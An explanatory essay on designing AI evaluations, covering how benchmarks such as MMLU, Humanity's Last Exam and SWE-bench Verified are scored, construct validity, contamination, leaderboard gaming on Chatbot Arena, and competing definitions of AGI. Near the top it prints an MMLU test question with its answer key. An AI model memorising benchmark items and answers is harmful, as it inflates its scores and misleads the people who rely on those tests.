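# Designing AI evaluations that measure both general and narrow ability

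## What benchmarks measure, and what breadth and depth mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task in the set is called an item. Most benchmarks in the news test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models take in text and continue it a fragment at a time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025.

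An evaluation suite is a set of benchmarks chosen together to support one claim about a system, and evaluators often reduce its results to a single number. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's newest model 65 on its Intelligence Index, against a median of 40 for comparable models. A score of 65 is hard to interpret without knowing how the answer to each question is scored.

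### One item, from prompt to score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, for years the most widely quoted benchmark for language models. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected by hand from practice exams and other free online sources. One high-school mathematics question is how many daps equal 42 baps, if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. The answer is C, 40, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps and 70 yaps equal 40 daps.

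For each question, a program gives the model a prompt containing a line that announces multiple-choice questions in the subject, up to five solved examples, the question with its lettered options, and the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the original version of the test, the program compared the probabilities of the letters A to D and took the most likely one as the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answered correctly. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, reached 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

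Small changes to this procedure can greatly change a model's score and rank. Hugging Face's 2023 article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* tested the same models on the same MMLU questions with three scoring programs. The first compared the four letters, as above. The second took the token the model was most likely to write, so a model got no credit if that token was an irrelevant word. The third compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.6%, 63.7% and 48.8% respectively. It beat Falcon 40B under the first two programs but fell behind it under the third. *When Benchmarks are Targets*, by Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, found that reordering the answer options, or changing how the program picks out the answer, could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking.

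The harness is the software that handles a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test. It matters even more when the model has to carry out a task than when it answers a multiple-choice question. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce the computations in published papers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had more decimal places. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Both changes were made together, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the harness.

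Newer question-and-answer tests mostly avoid multiple choice. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 expert contributors, and about three quarters of the questions need a short written answer. For one question, the model must give the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a second language model compares that answer with the stored one, so a fraction and the equivalent decimal both count as correct. The score therefore also depends on the second model's judgement.

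### The step from a score to an ability

A benchmark score records how a model did on one run of one set of items, and people infer the model's ability from it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such an ability a construct, the social scientists' word for a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) similarly cautions that its scores reflect performance and not underlying competence. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where people had the same trouble measuring personality.

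A score can overstate a model's ability because of lucky guesses or contamination, which is the inflation of a score when the test items, or close copies, were in the model's training data. For example, Phan and colleagues printed the hummingbird question as a sample, and *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, reprinted it in an appendix with the answer underneath. A model trained on that appendix could produce the right number without any knowledge of birds.

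Benchmarks can also understate ability, though this gets less attention. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the designers had planned, but the grader marked it as a failure. The choice of questions can also lower scores. Humanity's Last Exam tried each question on leading models before accepting it and rejected those the models could answer, so the very low scores at launch were partly a result of this filtering.

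A test may also measure something real, but not what people think it measures. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to 14,042 MMLU questions. More than three quarters of the questions are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and the overall ranking follows results on those questions more closely than results on the STEM questions. Someone who chose 50 models for reasoning-heavy work by overall score would miss about 22% of the 50 that rank highest on the STEM questions. The paper concludes that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts. This conclusion is less certain than the ranking result, because the division by subject only roughly matches the division between remembering and reasoning (college biology counts as STEM and formal logic does not), and the abilities estimated from the two groups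 of questions correlated at 0.965 across the models.

Some researchers build the distinction into their scoring. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) separates an "accuracy space", based on the share of items a model got right, from an "ability space", based on an estimate that also accounts for which items it got right. Two models with the same number of correct answers can then receive different ability estimates.

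Even a sound score needs a comparison, and the usual one is a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The result depends heavily on which group is chosen. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, above the 34.5% scored by crowd workers without special training but far below the roughly 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. The expert figure combines the results of top exam-takers, where such results existed, with educated guesses where they did not, though it is often quoted as if a panel of experts had been tested.

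### Breadth, depth and profiles

Breadth, or generality, is the range of different kinds of task a system can do to a stated standard. People tend to leave out the standard, but a system's breadth depends on it. GPT-3 scored below the expert estimate in all 57 MMLU subjects, so it had no breadth by that standard. If the standard is beating chance, GPT-3 met it in most subjects. Breadth also depends on which kinds of task are counted. MMLU covers subjects from marketing to law, but every question is a choice among four options, so a high score across the subjects is evidence of wide knowledge and rather weak evidence that the system could draft a contract or run a campaign.

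Depth is how well a system performs within one kind of task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting one of the longest arguments in modern mathematics in a form that a computer can check line by line. Depth does not require breadth. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, perform very well at those tasks but can do almost nothing else.

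A capability profile shows a system's results separately for each ability or domain. GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU, but its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. A profile is jagged when results are very high in some domains and poor in others. The One Useful Thing essay *Superhuman?* describes a model from the time of GPT-4 that could make good medical diagnoses but then get the simple arithmetic of a prescription wrong.

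People find this odd because they expect related skills to go together, as they usually do in a person. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, found unevenness even between neighbouring sciences. They gave language models 155 open-ended research questions and counted how many ideas each model could produce before it began to repeat itself or become incoherent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and worse in nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. These particular strengths are probably of little interest now, because newer models have replaced both and a count of ideas that a judge model accepts is a rough measure of creativity.

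An average score hides how performance varies across fields. A system that scores 70% in each of ten fields has the same 70% average as one that scores 100% in seven of them and 0% in the other three.

### From chess to agents

The early public tests of machine intelligence were contests at a single task, above all chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the result was beyond dispute, but the match tested only chess. Shared datasets came next. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from 2009, let any laboratory run its program on the same pictures and compare error rates, but the task was still only to recognize what was in a photograph.

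Language researchers then began to combine several tasks into one benchmark. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) appeared in 2018, and within a year the best models had passed the human score on it. SuperGLUE was designed to be harder, but models reached human-level performance on it in about another year. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that such tests missed important parts of language understanding, and designed MMLU around subjects that people have to study. They expected it to remain difficult for a long time. By January 2025, according to Phan and colleagues, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU.

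A test is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish this from stagnation, in which top models bunch together well below the ceiling and a later advance can spread them out again. They examined 60 benchmarks for language models and rated saturation as high or very high on 29, because the top scores had drawn so close together. If the test was valid, saturation may simply mean that the models have learned to do the task.

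All the tests in this history so far date from before 2025. Leading systems have saturated them, so high scores are now largely expected. Scale AI, which co-created Humanity's Last Exam, puts GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in the same class as MMLU. Humanity's Last Exam is also becoming saturated, though more slowly. The models that Phan and colleagues tested at launch scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports a record of 48.4% in February 2026, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% that June, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions.

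Since then, much of the interest has moved to agents, which are models that use software tools to complete tasks in many steps. Each test item is a task in a simulated or real computer environment. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets a bug report from a real software project and must repair the code, and the grader runs the project's own tests. In OSWorld, the agent operates a whole computer, and scripts inspect the files and settings it leaves behind. The grader usually checks the result and ignores what the agent says about it. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. These tests also become less useful over time. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to above 80% in one year, and Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that the scores increasingly reflect how much of the projects'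 code a model had seen in training.

None of these tests measures both how broad a system's competence is and how strong it is in its best fields. To measure breadth, a designer needs items from many kinds of task at a level that ordinary competent people reach, so that failures reveal gaps. A leading model gets nearly all such items right in its strong fields, so they can't show how far its ability extends beyond that level. A good undergraduate and a system that can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem might both score 98% in mathematics. To measure peak ability, the designer needs items at or beyond the limit of what experts can do. A score near zero on those items in some field could mean that the system falls just short of the best specialists, or that it has no ability in the field at all.

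## Why one benchmark cannot establish general ability

The best-known objection to inferring general ability from a benchmark comes from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The title refers to a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and ends up outside. The paper argues that researchers also mistook a limited collection for everything when they treated ImageNet and GLUE as measures of general progress in vision and language. It concludes that no such dataset can stand for general ability, however large it grows, because each is a finite collection that particular people assembled in a particular context, partly from whatever tasks were convenient.

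A benchmark contains a fixed number of items from particular sources, while general ability covers an open-ended range of tasks, nearly all of them outside the benchmark. A score is therefore evidence of general ability only if the items are a fair sample of that range, or if success on them predicts success on the other tasks in it. The argument against relying on a single benchmark is that it meets neither condition.

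A finite test can support a broad claim if its items are sampled from a nearly complete list of what the claim covers. A pollster can question a thousand people and describe a country of fifty million because the names come from such a list. A test designer can do much the same for a narrow ability, for instance by sampling at random from the huge number of bug reports in public Python projects. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that intelligence covers. Somebody has to decide which kinds of task count and how many of each to include, and two reasonable people would produce different tests. A benchmark's finite size is therefore a strong objection to claims of general intelligence, but a much weaker one to claims about one well-defined skill.

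A test can predict performance on tasks it doesn't contain. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at arithmetic, so a psychologist can learn something about a person's arithmetic from a vocabulary test. Designers of AI benchmarks have to check whether the same links hold in language models.

### How often designers check

Andrew Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers justify inferring an ability from a score in their 2025 review, *Measuring what Matters*. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. For each paper, one of 29 experts recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how the designers scored them and what they claimed about the results.

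About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

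Convenient sources of questions can also bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. Many designers reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME results are poor evidence of how it handles large numbers.

The review's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has separated the contribution of each skill.

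The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted. A benchmark may also be valid even if its designers never argued that it was.

One way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare it with other benchmarks. If two tests both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). Results from the two tests should also agree more closely with each other than with results from tests of something else (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes these two checks as the core of construct validity in its original form.

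*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 openly available models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings give 1. The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a tau of 0.55, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs. They agreed more closely with tests of common sense, with an average tau of 0.64, so at least one of them must be measuring a good deal besides mathematics. Two tests are a small sample, and the models were all far smaller than today's leading systems. Still, for about one in five pairs of these models, GSM8K and MathQA gave opposite answers about which was better at mathematics.

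### When the score becomes a target

The argument so far assumes that nobody is trying to raise the scores, but companies use them to advertise models and customers use them to choose products. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the popular version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart, the economist it is named after, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control.

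Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings that work much like chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival.

Each rating depends partly on luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating. That rating will on average be too high, because the company has picked the luckiest version. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much luck matters, they entered one model twice under different names. It got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They also entered two different versions of a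 larger model, which got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It notes that the ratings of the identical entries were within the expected margin of error. LMArena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. It also says that any developer may test privately, under a policy it published in March 2024.

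LMArena has a good case against the largest number in the paper, a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions. That result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which Singh and colleagues had to assume, and elsewhere the paper gives a gain of only about 50 points for 20 versions. But a small inflation can still matter on a crowded leaderboard. Four models fell within the 17 points between the identical entries, so an extra 11 points might move a model up two or three places. Some of the 38-point gap between the different versions may reflect a real difference in quality. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is a good thing, which is hard to object to. LMArena has an interest in this dispute, and so do many of the paper's authors, who work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard.

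Developers can also train a model for a particular test. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Their MMLU scores were 66.5% and 65.9%, respectively. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge and isn't the same as the live site. That is a fair objection to using the results to estimate how much companies have gained on the leaderboard, but the experiment is still good evidence that training can more than double a model's win rate on one test without improving its score on another.

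This differs from contamination, because the model need not have seen any of the test questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls it training on the test task and says explicitly that it isn't malpractice. Students who work through past papers aren't cheating either, but if only some of them have done so, the results are a poor guide to who is most able.

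### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is an example of a benchmark whose scores became ambiguous. OpenAI released it in August 2024 to measure how well models could fix real software without help. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes this skill as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety framework. So OpenAI wanted the test to help judge how capable a model was in absolute terms, as well as which model was best.

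The test has 500 problems, each based on an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model starts from the code as it was before the repair and can't see the tests used to grade its work. Some of those tests failed before the human repair and passed afterwards. Others passed both before and after, and are used to check whether the model's changes broke other parts of the program. The model gets credit only if every test passes. To choose the 500 problems, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidates from an earlier benchmark, with three engineers independently checking each one.

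By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The remaining failures might have come from limits in the models or faults in the test. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these had serious faults. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full test, and any faults among the other 362 would raise that share. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%.

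The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test so narrow that it rejected correct repairs. In one case the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a model that fixed the bug but gave its function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't asked for. One such problem came from a repair that dealt with three separate issues in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

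OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its solution from little more than an ID number. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so it's unclear how much contamination raised each model's score.

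The faulty tests made the contamination more damaging. A strong programmer who has never seen the project will fail a problem that depends on an unstated name, while a weaker one who remembers the original repair may pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which software release had introduced it. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible without this kind of knowledge, a model could score at most about 84% on skill alone, or less if other problems were also faulty. The best models already scored 81%. At that level, a two-point rise could come from better software repair or from more training exposure to these 12 projects.

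OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

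These benchmarks share a weakness because their tests come from software projects, where programmers write tests to check their own repair and have no reason to allow for every other correct one. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published coding leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on whatever cleaner subset exists.

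### The case for rankings

Faulty items distort scores more than rankings, because every model faces the same faults. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found that 25 of the 98 graded tasks in SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, included a test that relied on a name or file path the model could not infer. Parts of the software with such a hidden requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Yet the ranking of the systems held up when Ding removed the affected tests. Ding also found that hidden requirements were almost absent from benchmarks whose designers had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests, so designers can largely avoid the problem.

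Benchmarks have also made it possible to compare research. If each group reports results on its own data, outsiders can't tell whose method is better. Raji and colleagues trace the solution to the Common Task Framework, in which competing groups work on the same data and are scored by an agreed rule. They accept this use, but dispute the claim that benchmarks measure general ability.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives the fullest defence of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most of the criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to keep test data locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and competed on the same images for years. Models that ranked higher on ImageNet still tended to rank higher on other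 image datasets, even though this should have made the results worthless. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy figures didn't carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

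*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) notes that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. Models in the ImageNet era mostly had, but each language model has its own mixture of training text, which its developers often keep secret. Hardt agrees that this threatens the rankings as well as the scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether uneven preparation explains the disagreement between benchmarks. They gave all 61 models the same extra training on practice examples for each benchmark, then tested them on separate questions. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from a tau of 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.55 to 0.84. After the training, these two agreed with each other more closely than the mathematics benchmarks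 did with any other group of tests, as they should if both measure mathematics. This is good evidence that uneven preparation caused much of the original disagreement.

Ranking models after equal training changes what the ranking means. Zhang (2026) explains in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that these rankings show which model adapts best, while ordinary leaderboards show which works best immediately. Most people use a model as it comes, so the ordinary ranking is more relevant to them. The experiment used mainly multiple-choice tests and no agents, and it's uncertain whether the result would hold for the largest models.

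A reliable ranking also doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular purpose. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how reliable rankings and scores each are when test conditions change, using nine benchmarks of AI agents. Scores were consistently less reliable than rankings. On several benchmarks, the reliability of scores stayed near zero even as extra tasks made the rankings more reliable. Unreliable scores are a problem for uses like the one OpenAI had in mind for SWE-bench Verified, where the question is whether a model has crossed a threshold.

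### What one score can support

Suppose a company announces that its model scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Readers can safely conclude that the model, with the company's harness, produced changes that passed the tests on about four in five of these problems. They can also reasonably conclude that the model is better at this kind of work than one that scored 40% when the test was new. A gap that large is hard to explain by luck or faulty items, and OpenAI still considers the early gains a strong signal of real progress.

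An 80% score on a benchmark of Python bugs doesn't show that a model would fix four in five bugs in a private company's software, which it has never seen and which may not be in Python. It also doesn't show that the model is a better programmer than a rival that scored 79%. To support either conclusion, evaluators would have to test the models on new problems from that company's software. A claim of general intelligence would need much broader evidence, because even a perfect test of software repair doesn't measure the ability to diagnose a patient or plan a journey.

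A low score can sometimes be more conclusive than a high one. If someone claims that a system can do any office task a competent person can, and it repeatedly fails one such task on a fair test, the claim is false, whatever the system scores elsewhere. The test must be fair because, as the SWE-bench audits showed, a benchmark can mark a correct solution as wrong. A high score would not establish the claim, because the test covers only one kind of task.

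## Deciding what the evaluation should show

The first step in designing an evaluation is to write down the claim that its results should support. "This system has general intelligence" is too vague, because two evaluators could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether it was true. One might want to see many kinds of task done to a professional standard, while the other might want proof that the system can learn a task nobody prepared it for.

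*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. It also sorts them by which tasks count, from anything at all to the important things that humans can do.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. To test that, an evaluator would need a list of paid work, weighted by value, and comparisons with the people who do it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) reviews this definition and eight others. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Murray Shanahan defines AGI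 as a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person, so a test of it would have to include a period of learning. Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning written mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is good evidence of the ability to formalize proofs, but no evidence of the ability to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

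The definitions also set very different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult across a list of cognitive abilities. A definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

### Levels of AGI

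Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the single threshold with a grid. The rows are levels of performance, or depth. The columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The example systems date from 2023, so the last column does not cover current models.

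| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Jigsaw's toxicity detectors, Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, PaLI, Watson, the best language models at short essays and simple coding | None yet |
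| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A general system is rated at the level it meets or exceeds on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so its overall rating was Emerging AGI. The rating depends on what a system can do, so a system can qualify as AGI without having a body, being conscious or being deployed. Autonomy is rated on a separate scale.

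The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. An AI's English writing, for example, should be compared with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. The Competent level is therefore much harder to reach in some fields than in others. In topology, nearly everyone who can do research is a specialist. Morris and colleagues don't apply the rule consistently. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, which compares it with the public and not with skilled illustrators.

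The word "most" causes more trouble. The paper first requires a given level on "most" tasks, but elsewhere suggests that passing the majority of a future benchmark would be enough in practice. It then says the required share will probably be very high, though below 100%. A system that reached the median on 60% of tasks would be a Competent AGI on the looser reading and an Emerging AGI on the stricter one. Morris and colleagues openly leave the share and the list of tasks undecided, and they propose no benchmark. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the paper also sets no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, so Google DeepMind keeps control of both. The company's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), begins to fill the gap with a taxonomy of cognitive abilities.

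The top of the scale is also disputed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as more capable than large organizations of humans. That is a much higher standard than outperforming each human individually, although Legg is an author of both papers.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that the grid treats generality as a choice between narrow and general, when it comes in degrees. Above a zero level for systems that can't do any task, they propose five:

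- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks
- G.3: several domains that need different cognitive abilities
- G.4: most domains of human cognitive work
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks

They put AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2. The objection is a fair criticism of the grid, but less so of the definition behind it, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, and a range can be any size.

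The new scale has the opposite weakness, because its levels use terms like "mastery" and "successfully" without defining how good performance must be. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later, more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score G.3. An evaluator can avoid both problems by choosing a performance standard and reporting how many kinds of task the system performs to that standard. Repeating the count at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles would show how quickly breadth shrinks as the standard rises.

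### Counting the cost of a skill

A high score on any of these scales could come from long preparation for the tasks in the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is therefore a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or by supplying huge amounts of training data, which he calls experience. His example is a program that stores game situations with the right move for each and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game while having almost no ability to handle anything else. Playing chess well is probably a sign of general ability in a person, who had to learn the game, but not in a machine that someone built to play it.

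Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated scope of tasks. The measure accounts for a system's priors, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already seen. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

His formal model separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the task presents a situation, the learner generates a "skill program" to respond to it, and a scoring function grades the response. The learner uses the feedback to improve, and the cycle repeats. The evaluator then runs the last program, unchanged, on new situations from the same task. The program's average score is the measure of skill. Intelligence is a property of the learner, so a network trained to play one game is only a skill program, and the system under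 test is the training procedure that produced it.

An evaluator of a language model has to decide whether the learner is the finished model, which can learn from examples in a prompt, or the company's whole training process, which produced the model. The two could get very different scores.

Evidence for this kind of claim comes from tasks that the developers couldn't prepare for, along with a record of what the system knew at the start and how much practice it had. Chollet built a puzzle test called ARC for this purpose, the first in a series that now includes ARC-AGI-3. It assumes only the knowledge of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry that people seem to have from birth. The record is difficult to compile for a language model, because the model was trained on a vast amount of text that the developer may not disclose.

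*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the "one true" definition, and he accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when a particular task is the end goal. For example, a hospital choosing a system to read X-rays has little reason to care how many X-rays the system was trained on.

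### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and Wyder, with Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, would drop the word "general". They argue that humans are specialists who can't see the gaps in their own abilities. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet ordinary chess programs beat him easily. They propose aiming instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills.

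Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but people could still be able to learn an unusually wide range of the tasks that anyone would want to test. Carlsen's losses to computers show that the best human play is far from the best possible play, but they are weak evidence about how many other things he could learn.

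The paper's case for specialists also relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet had already replied that the theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, while the ones that arise in our world are a small and highly structured selection. A more practical argument is that a system with limited resources will predict protein structures better if it doesn't also have to fold laundry. That is plausible, but the model that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem is sold for general use. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system can succeed by specializing internally, which makes their prediction hard to refute.

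Their own standard is also hard to test. They reject OpenAI's definition partly because an evaluator would have to check an ever-growing set of tasks, but "any task humans can do" is just as open-ended. A system that learns ten new tasks quickly may be slow to learn the eleventh. They also don't define "useful" or say whether speed is measured in hours, examples or computation.

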